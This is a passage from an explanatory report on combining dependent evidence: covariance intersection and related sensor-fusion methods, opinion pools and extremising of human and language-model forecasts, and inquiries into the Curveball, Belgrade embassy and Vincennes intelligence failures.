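Here the weights are 4/3 and −1/3, and the fused variance is 0.8. The weight on b is negative because b tends to err in the same direction as a and about 1.6 times as far, so the gap between them indicates which way a is off. Software that assumed independence would use weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and report a variance of 0.8, but the true variance would be 1.31, which is worse than ignoring b.

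### How networks create dependence

Engineers rarely know C in a sensor network, where each node, such as a vehicle or a radar station, keeps its own running estimate and exchanges it with others. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) traces the dependence between these estimates to noise in sensors that interfere with each other, information that several nodes have in common, and process noise, which is target movement that the nodes' model does not predict.

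Process noise can make two trackers dependent even if they have never exchanged a message. Suppose the trackers' position errors are independent, each with a variance of 0.2. The target then brakes unexpectedly, which adds the same error, with a variance of 0.8, to both predictions. Each tracker's error now has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two errors is 0.8.

A shared prior can also make a fused estimate overconfident. Suppose two trackers start from the same initial report (variance 1) and each adds one independent measurement (also variance 1). Each tracker's estimate then has a variance of 0.5. Fusing the two estimates as if they were independent counts the initial report twice and gives a variance of 0.25, when the true variance of the fused estimate is 0.375.

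Loops are the worst case, because the double counting compounds. Suppose vehicles A and B each measure the position of a stationary object once, with a typical error of 10 metres. A sends its estimate to B, which fuses it with its own and now has information worth two measurements. B sends the result back, and A fuses it with its own estimate as if the two were independent. This counts A's measurement twice, for a total of three. If the vehicles keep exchanging fused estimates, the count rises to 5, 8, 13 and 21, reaching 144 after ten messages. A then calculates a typical error of 0.8 metres, but the true figure is 7.3 metres because there are still only two measurements.

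Engineers call this data incest or rumour propagation. *Distributed Multisensor Data Fusion under Unknown Correlation and Data Inconsistency* (Bakr and Lee, 2017) cites a 1999 British defence research report with "data incest" in its title. The loop can be longer than the one between A and B. *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions* (Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck, 2021) describes information returning to its origin after several hops and processing steps, by which time it no longer looks like the original.

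This overconfidence also makes later estimates worse. The standard formula gives A's next measurement a weight of 1/145, so A's estimate will hardly change if the object starts to move. Forsling and colleagues simulated a similar case in which a car and a truck track a van approaching a junction and share their estimates. Fusion that ignored the correlations worked fairly well at first, but as the double counting built up, the car's estimate became overconfident and overshot the point where the van turned left.

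In principle, each node could record how its errors relate to those of every other node, but Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues note in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that even two sensors would have to store a growing number of terms until they next fuse their estimates. The problem persists in newer systems. Graf (2026) warns in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, a textbook on groups of robots, that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails in such groups.

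### Covariance intersection

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection in 1997 for cases where C is unknown. It takes two estimates, a and b, with stated variances A and B, and a weight w between 0 and 1:

1/P = w/A + (1 − w)/B

fused estimate = P × [ w × a/A + (1 − w) × b/B ]

P is the result's reported variance, and the software usually chooses w to minimize P. For a position in two or three dimensions, A, B and P are matrices and 1/A is the inverse of A. Without the weights w and 1 − w, these would be the standard formulas for independent estimates. Engineers call it naive fusion when they apply those standard formulas to dependent estimates.

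The proof that P is never too small is short in one dimension. The fused estimate gives a the weight k = wP/A and b the weight l = (1 − w)P/B, so its true variance is k²A + l²B + 2klC. Since C can never exceed √(AB), the true variance is at most (k√A + l√B)². For any numbers u and v, (u + v)² is at most u²/w + v²/(1 − w). Using this with u = k√A and v = l√B gives:

true variance ≤ k²A/w + l²B/(1 − w) = P² × [ w/A + (1 − w)/B ] = P

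C no longer appears, so the bound holds for every possible correlation. Forsling and colleagues give the matrix version of the proof, which requires only that A and B are not themselves too small.

Fusion formulas add up information, measured as 1 divided by the variance. If both estimates contain the same piece of information, naive fusion counts it twice. Covariance intersection weights the information in one estimate by w and in the other by 1 − w, so it counts the shared piece once. But it also gives a weight below one to information that only one source has, which makes the method cautious.

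The errors of the two trackers that missed the same braking each had a variance of 1, and their correlation was 0.8. The true variance of the trackers' average is therefore (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. Naive fusion gives 0.5, and covariance intersection with w = 0.5 gives 1. The table shows how often each method's 95% interval would contain the true position if the errors were Gaussian.

| Method | Stated variance | Coverage if r = 0 | Coverage if r = 0.8 | Coverage if r = 1 |
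|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fusion | 0.5 | 95% | 86% | 83% |
| Covariance intersection | 1 | 99% | 96% | 95% |

Both methods give the same position here, halfway between the two estimates, and differ only in the stated confidence. In the loop between vehicles A and B, covariance intersection would have kept the stated error at 10 metres no matter how many messages the vehicles exchanged.

### Optimal for two estimates, unsettled for three

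Reinhardt and colleagues proved that when the correlation between two estimates is completely unknown, no other rule can give a smaller variance and still be safe. Their geometric proof represents each covariance matrix as an ellipse, with a larger ellipse for a larger error.

If the correlation between the two estimates were known, an engineer could fuse them in the best way for that correlation. A safe bound must be at least as large as the error of the best result for every possible correlation. The ellipses of these best results together fill exactly the region where the two original ellipses overlap, so the ellipse of any safe bound must contain that whole region. An earlier theorem by William Kahan shows that the only ellipses fitting tightly around the overlap have the form w/A + (1 − w)/B. Covariance intersection produces these ellipses, and its bound is safe, so no safe bound can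 be smaller.

Ellipsoidal intersection, a competing method, gives smaller variances than covariance intersection and has done well in simulations, but this proof implies that it understates the true error for some correlations.

The two-estimate proof does not carry over to three estimates. Reinhardt and colleagues give an example with three long, thin ellipses that cross at equal angles, so their overlap is a small hexagon. A circle of radius 0.58 fits around the hexagon, but the three-estimate version of covariance intersection gives a circle of radius 0.69, which means a variance about 40% larger. The example does not prove that a better rule exists, because containing the overlap is necessary for a safe bound but not sufficient. Bakr and Lee listed the general problem of three or more sources as open.

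The order of fusion matters too. Forsling and colleagues used covariance intersection to fuse three two-dimensional estimates, then summed the stated variances in the two directions. The total was 7.89 when they fused all three at once and 8.41 when they fused two first and then the third. Both answers are safe, but fusing in steps loses some precision. Ahmed and Frémont (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario*, use the stepwise version to combine the estimates of three simulated drones that track floating containers. They chose covariance intersection because the drones' estimates may share priors, observations or relayed information.

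### What caution costs

Conservative fusion guarantees only that the stated uncertainty is large enough, so its results can be badly underconfident. If ten independent sensors each have a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.1, but covariance intersection gives 1, the same as for a single sensor. Its 95% interval is then more than three times as wide as it needs to be. With one sensor of variance 1 and another of variance 4, the smallest P comes from setting w to 1, which discards the second sensor.

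The drawback is smaller when the sources are good at different things. Suppose one drone measures a position with a variance of 1 from east to west and 16 from north to south, and a second drone, looking from another side, has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.88 in both directions, which is much better overall than either drone alone. If the drones' errors were independent, the correct variance would be 0.94.

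For yes-or-no reports, the counterpart is a weighted average of the sources' log-odds, which forecasters call a logarithmic opinion pool. Three reports of military use then leave the probability at 0.80, which is right for copies but well below the 0.985 that three independent reports justify. The guarantee is weaker here because, as Forsling and colleagues point out, fusion problems outside the linear setting still lack a proper definition of "conservative".

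When a tracker applies covariance intersection repeatedly, the stated variance may become unnecessarily large, even though each step is the best available way to fuse two estimates. The optimality proof applies to a single fusion in which nothing is known about the correlation, and engineers usually know something about where their data came from.

### Using what is known about the dependence

Split covariance intersection divides each variance into a part that may be correlated with the other source (A₁ and B₁) and a part known to be independent (A₂ and B₂). It applies the cautious weights only to the parts that may be correlated:

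1/P = 1/(A₁/w + A₂) + 1/(B₁/(1 − w) + B₂)

For the two trackers, the braking contributes 0.8 to each tracker's variance and the private error contributes 0.2. With w = 0.5, each term is 1/(1.6 + 0.2), so P is 0.9, which equals the true variance. The gain depends on a correct split, and the guarantee no longer holds if an engineer puts a shared error in the independent part.

In this example, the engineer has information that split covariance intersection cannot use. The braking affects both trackers identically, so its contribution to C is also known. In *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection*, Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2025) extend the method to use known correlations between errors, so that only errors with unknown correlation need cautious treatment. They prove that no smaller bound is safe for two estimates under these assumptions, which extends the earlier proof to more problems.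 They also state that nobody had previously studied the theoretical performance of the original split method, although it worked well in practice.

Inverse covariance intersection starts from a different assumption, that the two estimates are dependent because they contain some common information. If its variance G were known, the correct step would be to subtract the duplicate:

1/P = 1/A + 1/B − 1/G

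Since G is unknown, the method replaces it with wA + (1 − w)B, which covers any information the two could share. For the two drones, it gives a variance of 1.06 in each direction, compared with 1.88 for covariance intersection and 0.94 for independent errors. Process noise does not fully fit the assumption, and Forsling and colleagues report that the method can handle it only to some degree.

A channel filter keeps a record of G. The nodes at either end of a link store what has already passed along it and subtract that when they fuse. In the loop between vehicles A and B, A would receive information worth two measurements, subtract the one it had sent, and get 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, which is correct. The record covers only that link, so if A's measurement also reached B through a third vehicle, the filter would not detect the duplication. In *On Optimal Distributed Kalman Filtering in Non-ideal Situations*,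 Reinhardt, Noack and Hanebeck explain that this subtraction suits hierarchical networks and also requires either negligible process noise or communication at every time step.

Radtke and colleagues go further and attach something close to provenance to every estimate. Each node stores a list of the individual noise terms that have entered its estimate and sends the list with the estimate. The receiving node compares this list with its own to reconstruct C. Because the lists grow with every time step, the method keeps only the most recent terms and accounts for the older ones with a bound like that of covariance intersection.

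They tested the new method on two sensors that repeatedly exchanged estimates, over 1,000 simulated runs. To measure calibration, they divided the squared error by the value the stated variance implied, so 1 means calibrated and anything above 1 means overconfident. Naive fusion diverged so quickly that they left it out of the plot, while covariance intersection was well below 1, which means it was underconfident. When the new method kept a record of the last five steps of noise, it came close to the best possible result in both accuracy and calibration. With only two steps of measurement noise recorded, it was about as accurate as covariance intersection.

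In the paper's test on a sparse network of 25 sensors, one version of the method ignored measurements that the sensors had in common. This should have made it overconfident, yet its calibration score was close to 1. The paper suggests that the correlations may have cancelled because of symmetries in the set-up. If so, a good score on one simulated network is weak evidence that the method will be well calibrated on another.

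Where records are missing, a system could try to estimate the dependence from the network's behaviour. In *Estimating and exploiting the degree of independent information in distributed data fusion*, Julier (2009) tried two simple ways of doing this and used the result in an "overweighted" form of covariance intersection. For the two trackers, weights adding up to 1.11 instead of 1 would give the correct variance of 0.9. Julier also found that correlations in even a simple network behave in a "complicated and counterintuitive" way. If the estimated correlation is too low, the result is no longer guaranteed to be safe. Records are better evidence than estimates, but keeping them takes a lot of resources, and they help only if every node passes them on.

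### A bias that every source shares

All these methods assume that each source's stated variance covers its own errors. If an engineer knows that satellite images are often misaligned with the map by about 5 metres, and includes this in every source's variance, covariance intersection handles the shared error correctly. If nobody has allowed for the misalignment, it is a bias that no value of C accounts for.

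Suppose the two trackers with variance 1 and correlation 0.8 also share an offset of 3 that neither accounts for. Covariance intersection still gives a variance of 1, but its 95% interval contains the true position only about 14% of the time. The gap between the two estimates doesn't reveal the offset, because the offset moves both equally. AI models trained on similar data could share errors in the same way.

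Reinhardt and colleagues give an example of bias caused by an assumption that all the sensors shared. They simulated 100 sensors using a method that can match a central computer exactly, provided that every sensor has the correct number of working sensors. The sensors' calculations assumed 20 failures, but only 15 sensors had failed. Although more sensors were working than expected, the average error was 3.83 in one direction and 2.69 in the other, compared with 0.12 and 0.14 for a central filter. The researchers show that this bias depends on the target's true position and can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed variance could cover it. They calculate a correction from the measurements that the sensors actually made. The ten analysts with the misaligned satellite image would likewise need information from outside the image, such as the surveyed position of a landmark in it.

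## When does pooling forecasts make them too cautious rather than too sure?

Averaging forecasts makes the result too cautious when the forecasters have different evidence. Two people who each have a separate good reason to expect an event should be surer together than either is alone, but an average can never be more confident than the most confident forecast in it. The same limit keeps an average from becoming too extreme when forecasters share evidence, which can happen with methods that count that evidence twice.

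### Two forecasters who both say 0.8

An opinion pool is a formula that merges several people's or models' probabilities into one. The linear pool averages the probabilities themselves and goes back at least to a 1961 paper by Mervyn Stone, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds instead:

linear pool = w1 × p1 + w2 × p2

log-odds of the logarithmic pool = w1 × log( p1/(1 − p1) ) + w2 × log( p2/(1 − p2) )

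In both pools, the weights w1 and w2 add up to one. With equal weights, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.7 in the linear pool and 0.75 in the logarithmic pool. If one forecast is exactly 0, the logarithmic pool gives 0 even when the other forecast is high, as Dempster's rule does, but the linear pool does not.

Suppose two forecasters start from even odds about the building, and each arrives at a 0.8 probability of military use. Both pools give 0.8, which is correct if the forecasters read the same report. If they read separate, independent reports, the correct answer is 0.94. If the second forecaster has a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise reads an independent report, it is 0.86. The forecasts are the same in all three cases, so a formula that uses only the forecasts can't determine which answer is correct.

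A track record would help show how often the two forecasters use independent reports. Forecasters like these would point in opposite directions for 32% of buildings if they always used independent reports, 16% if the second copied half the time, and none if the second always copied.

### The average of calibrated forecasts

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that a weighted average of two or more calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated unless the forecasts are always identical or one has all the weight. The table shows how this happens for 1,000 buildings, half of them military, when two forecasters use independent reports.

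| Reports | Buildings | Average forecast | Share that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both military | 340 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| One of each | 320 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both civilian | 340 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Each forecaster is calibrated, since 80% of the buildings they put at 0.8 are military. But their average is too low when both expect military use and too high when both expect civilian use.

The general proof takes a few lines. Let Y be 1 if the building is military and 0 if not, and let p be the plain average of p1 and p2. If p1 is calibrated, the average of p1 × Y over many cases equals the average of p1², and the same goes for p2. The average of p × Y is therefore the average of (p1² + p2²)/2. If p were calibrated too, this would have to equal the average of p². But:

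p² = (p1² + p2²)/2 − (p1 − p2)²/4

If the two forecasters ever differ, the average of p² is therefore too small for p to be calibrated. Because it is too small rather than too large, outcomes tend to exceed p where p is high and fall short of it where p is low, so p is too cautious on average. This argument does not assume that the forecasters are independent.

The size of the error depends on how much the forecasters disagree. If the stated probabilities in the table were right, the average forecast would have a Brier score of 0.189, but its actual score is 0.131. The difference of 0.058 is twice the average value of (p1 − p2)²/4. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives the general result that a linear pool's underconfidence is twice the expected disagreement among its members.

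Even so, the average is more accurate than either forecaster alone, each of whom has a Brier score of 0.160. Replacing 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.94 and 0.06 would lower the Brier score further, to 0.118.

### Extremising

Extremising means pushing an average towards 0 or 1. The usual formula is:

t(p) = pᵃ / ( pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ )

Extremizing a pooled forecast multiplies its log-odds by a factor a. Setting a = 2 turns a forecast of 0.8 into 0.94, which is the right answer for two independent reports. If the reports are copies of each other, a should be 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged. If the forecasters start from even odds and their evidence has Gaussian errors of equal size, the right value of a is the effective number of sources.

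Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two reasons for extremising pooled forecasts, which means moving them closer to 0 or 1. One is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If the best possible forecast is 0.9, an individual can be at most 0.1 too high but up to 0.9 too low. Suppose one forecaster says 0.9, a second overstates the odds ninefold and says 0.99, and a third understates them ninefold and says 0.5. Their mean is only 0.80, although the median is still 0.9.

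The other cause affects the median as well. Sensible forecasters are cautious because they know they are missing information, and each may be well calibrated. But when they are missing different information, the group has more information than any one member, so its forecast should be less cautious.

Baron and colleagues tested this on the first year of a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. That year, 1,973 of their volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers looked for the value of *a* that gave the best Brier score on 80 questions with two possible answers.

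| Forecasters | Pooled by | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Consistent with the theory, the median needs less extremising than the mean because the ends of the scale don't affect it. Experts' forecasts also need less than non-experts', presumably because experts believe they are missing less information. After extremising, the non-experts' mean scored best.

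These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers chose the value of a using the same questions they scored, and they excluded as misleading one question whose average forecast was on the wrong side of 0.5. Extremising makes forecasts worse on questions like that. With a = 3.08, an average of 0.3 for an event that then happens becomes 0.07, and its Brier score worsens from 0.49 to 0.87.

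Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, average the log-odds, which largely corrects for the probability scale ending at 0 and 1, and then move the result further from 50%. They derived the formula from a model of how experts estimate probabilities and applied it to forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. It has only one parameter to fit, which limits the risk of overfitting it to one set of questions. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, compared several ways of making the correction. Of the simpler ones, correcting each person's forecasts and then averaging the log-odds did best. Its Brier score was 26.7% better than that of simple averaging, and it did better on 86% of individual problems.

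### When extremising backfires

The clearest case is when both forecasters always read the same report. Setting a = 2 then worsens the average Brier score from 0.160 to 0.180.

Extremising can also make forecasts worse if the individual forecasters are overconfident. *Forecast combinations* cites a 2004 finding by Stephen Hora that linear pooling can then produce forecasts that are better calibrated than the individual ones. Suppose two forecasters with independent evidence are each right 80% of the time but always state 94% confidence. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time, so their plain average is calibrated. Extremising it with a = 2 would raise it to 99.6%, which is too high. Baron and colleagues report finding cases in later research where the best a was below 1, which pulls forecasts towards 50%.

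A third problem is that the formula moves every forecast away from 0.5, whereas *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) notes that the correct move is away from the prior. Suppose only 10% of buildings in an area are military, and two forecasters with independent evidence each put one building at 0.3. Both forecasts are above the prior, so both reflect evidence for military use, and together that evidence raises the probability to 0.62. Extremising with a = 2 instead lowers the forecast from 0.3 to 0.16.

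### Analysts who were not sure enough

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found that analysts in a Canadian government unit were too cautious in their forecasts, although warnings about intelligence analysis often assume that analysts are too sure of themselves. They examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The unit's internal reports gave each forecast a number, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain", and outside experts later judged whether the event had happened.

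The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 0.5 in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Their main fault was underconfidence, which was greater for harder questions and for those that mattered more to policymakers. People are usually more overconfident on hard questions, so Mandel and Barnes suspect that a professional norm of caution made the analysts underconfident. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. The political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock did not face the same pressure, and they were overconfident.

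The forecasts were also pooled in a loose sense, because managers reviewed them and other officials commented on drafts. The study doesn't show whether this made them more cautious.

Using a = 2.2 in the formula above reduced the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Rounding the results to the unit's own scale worked almost as well, but it turned every 9 out of 10 into 10 out of 10, where one failed forecast would make the log score infinite. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the adjustment.

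The good results exclude about 16% of the unconditional forecasts, which had no number because their wording was too vague, and about 20% of those with numbers, which had no clear outcome. Counting the vague ones as fifty-fifty raised the Brier score to 0.097, which is still good. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, started from 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used verbal probabilities that could be converted into numbers. It found underconfidence again and no sign that easy topics explained the accuracy. Both studies are good evidence that analysts are not always overconfident. But because they cover forecasts of political events that were often months away, they are weak evidence about judgments made under time pressure, such as what a building is used for.

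### Language models that hedge

In *AIA Forecaster*, a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that language models hedge towards 0.5 when they forecast world events. A model might give 0.6 to an event with a true probability of 0.85. The small language model that gave overconfident answers to trivia questions is therefore a poor guide to how larger systems make such forecasts. Alur and colleagues suspect that this hedging comes from training on human ratings.

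The system runs ten agents that search the news separately. A supervisor model then looks up the points where they disagree, and a final step multiplies the log-odds by √3 (about 1.73). The table gives Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1182 |
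| Mean of ten agents | 0.1140 |
| Ten agents and supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Ten agents, supervisor and extremising | 0.1076 |
| Median superforecaster | 0.1110 |

The system scores better than the superforecasters only after extremising, and the difference is not statistically significant. Extremising also improves the superforecasters' median, but the system stayed ahead even when Alur and colleagues used the best extremising factor for the superforecasters. Because the ten agents share much of their knowledge, the gain from extremising probably comes more from undoing the hedging than from combining separate evidence.

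The amount of correction fitted on one set of questions did not transfer perfectly to another. When the researchers fitted it on a different benchmark and applied it to the mean of the ten agents' forecasts, the score was 0.1104, a little over half the improvement from using √3. Not all studies find the same bias. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cites results from Prophet Arena, another forecasting test, where language models were impressively calibrated.

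Alur and colleagues also had a language model read all ten forecasts and give its own combined figure. The result scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor did better by searching for new information and replacing the mean only when it was highly confident in the change.

On a harder set of 1,610 questions from prediction markets, the full system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, so including the system's forecasts improved accuracy even though the system was less accurate than the market.

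### How the models compare with people

The tests above used questions whose answers were already known, so a search could return an article written after the event. Alur and colleagues estimated that this happened in about 1.65% of search results and found that it barely affected their scores. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of the evidence, still treats claims that AI matches superforecasters as doubtful when they rest on such tests.

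Live tournaments avoid the problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The AI team was 20 points per question behind in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 behind in spring 2026 and 0.26 behind in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to show which side is better (p = 0.935), although the top four individual places still went to people. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament in August. (He works with a company that enters such systems.)

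In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced a similar result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasting company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. That criticism of the benchmark is fair, but it does not apply to the Metaculus results. The institute had planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

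### Which models to pool

Adding more models doesn't reliably help. In the summer tournament, Wilson's combination of the ten best AI systems was 0.26 points behind the professionals, while the combination of all 274 was 12.08 points behind.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two weaker models could match a stronger one. The researchers sorted 70 language-model forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and formed 1,121 pairs that left out the best forecaster in each group. A linear pool with weights learned from separate questions matched or beat the best forecaster for 28% of the pairs, compared with 7% for a learned logarithmic pool and 6% for a simple average. At least one pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups. The number of groups rose to 12 with three models and was 11 again with four or five.

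The learned linear pool was also at least as well calibrated as the best forecaster for 69% of pairs, compared with 26% for the logarithmic pool. This is consistent with Ranjan and Gneiting because the learned weights did not have to add up to one. Such a pool can lower every forecast if the models overestimate how often events happen. Scaling the log-odds can only move forecasts towards or away from 0.5, which may explain part of the difference.

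A pooled forecast benefits from differences between models as well as from their accuracy. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every allowed way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best team used two forecasts from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy on its own, but excluding it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that one could largely replace the other.

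## How did conflicting and copied evidence mislead intelligence and targeting before modern AI?

Official inquiries into four US mistakes between 1988 and 2003 show in some detail how people and software combined the evidence. Intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because of one informant. The CIA chose a building in Belgrade as a bombing target, and it turned out to be the Chinese embassy. A US cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, and Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets. In all but the Patriot case, the inquiry found that someone on the US side already had information that contradicted the judgment.

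### One informant and almost 100 reports

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies jointly stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The claim was wrong. In earlier estimates, the agencies had said only that Iraq could have such weapons. According to the presidential WMD Commission's 2005 *Case Study* on Iraq, they changed their assessment largely because an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, said that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile facilities.

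Curveball was an informant for a foreign intelligence service, which would not let US officers question him. The service passed its notes to a Pentagon intelligence office, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The office saw itself as a "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether to believe him. But analysts could check only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, so nobody properly tested whether he was honest or had the access he claimed.

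Three other people had each provided one report of mobile facilities, and the 2002 estimate attributed its conclusion to "multiple sensitive sources". One of the three had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Pentagon office had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and analysts began using the report again that July. Another of the three withdrew his claims after the war.

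The number of reports from Curveball should have counted for very little. Suppose there was a one-in-five chance that someone hoping for asylum would invent such a story if Iraq had no mobile facilities. The likelihood ratio for all his reports together is then at most 1/0.2, or 5. Starting from even odds, that justifies at most 83% confidence, and more reports from him can't raise it unless someone checks their details against other sources. The commission noticed the same problem in the president's daily briefings, where a steady run of reports on one topic looked like confirmation even if they all came from one source.

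Some CIA officials also overestimated how much evidence there was. In autumn 2002, a representative of the foreign service warned a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed other sources supported the assessment.

The supporting evidence was weaker than it looked. A CIA memorandum said that US contractors had built a working replica of Curveball's design. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later investigated and concluded that apparently only drawings had existed. Even a working replica would have shown only that the design was feasible, and an invented design can be feasible too.

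Contradictory evidence had little effect. In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used. Analysts discounted this and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. In another memorandum, the CIA said that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors indicated that the facilities were "well hidden".

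That reasoning can't be right, however good Iraq was at hiding things. If inspectors had a 50% chance of finding real facilities, a fruitless search would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 for their existence. If Iraq's concealment cut that chance to 5%, the ratio would be 0.95. Better concealment moves the ratio closer to 1 but never above it, so a fruitless search can't be evidence that the facilities exist.

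The analysts had reason to be suspicious, because they had learned after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's weapons programmes were much larger than they had thought. The commission accepted that suspecting a hidden programme was reasonable, but found that the suspicion had become a presumption. It blamed this presumption more than it blamed the managers who failed to pass on doubts about Curveball. After the invasion, investigators found no mobile programme, and travel records showed that Curveball had been abroad at the time of a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed at one of the facilities. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

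### Databases with the same error

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 metres away. CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to a House committee in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

The CIA had a street address for the supply agency but needed coordinates. An officer worked them out from three maps, using a land navigation technique that gives only an approximate location. None of the maps showed the agency's headquarters or the embassy's current site. CIA staff reviewed the target at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had located it. The file contained no warning that the position was approximate, so later reviewers treated it as exact.

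Reviewers at the US military's European headquarters and the Joint Staff compared the coordinates in the file with those an analyst had entered in a database. Tenet called this "circular". The two sets of coordinates would have matched whether or not the location was right, so the match had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Reviewers also searched databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites near the target. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at its old site, about four miles away, which the embassy had left in 1996. Three databases that each had a 10% chance of missing an embassy's move would all miss it in one case in 1,000 if their errors were independent, but in one case in ten if they all depended on the same person to report the move.

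Tenet did not say that the databases had copied one another, and they could have shared the error without copying. US officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address, but nobody had entered it in the databases. The databases were meant to list targets, so foreign embassies received little attention.

One intelligence officer, who had heard about the target by chance, suspected the location was wrong because he remembered that the supply agency was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples. That evening he found information that supported his memory, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he called again on 7 May, the aircraft were already on their way. Officers in Europe said they had understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters.

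This account comes from Tenet, who headed the agency that made the mistake, but it is quite damaging to the CIA, which makes it more credible on how the checks failed. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reports that China did not accept the US apology. Similar questions about checking targets arose after the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

### A climbing airliner that the crew thought was diving

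On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The military's inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), compared the ship's data recordings with what the crew reported.

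| | Ship's recordings | Ship's report after the shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily to 13,500 feet | Descending, at 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 383 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Civilian code only | Also a military code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |

The military code was probably genuine but came from another aircraft. Flight 655 had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. The operator who checked identification signals had selected the airliner on his screen, but his equipment stayed set to receive signals from the area around the airport after the plane left. The weather that day carried signals unusually far, so the equipment could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and most of the crew accepted it. One officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial flight, and Rogers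 raised a hand to acknowledge this.

The F-14 label affected how the crew interpreted other evidence. Rogers later listed more than a dozen reasons for considering the aircraft hostile, including that F-14s could attack ships and could fly with their radar off, which would explain why the Vincennes had detected no radar from the plane. These points matter only if the aircraft is an F-14. The captain of another US ship, the USS Sides, took the same lack of radar signals as one reason to think the plane was no threat. But an airliner carries a weather radar that should also have been detectable, so the lack of signals was weak evidence either way.

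The crew's recent experience also made a fighter seem likely. In the previous month, US ships in the area had challenged aircraft 150 times, including Iranian military aircraft 125 times and airliners twice. But ships choose which aircraft to challenge, and more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week. The crew had a schedule on board that listed Flight 655, but the flight took off 27 minutes late.

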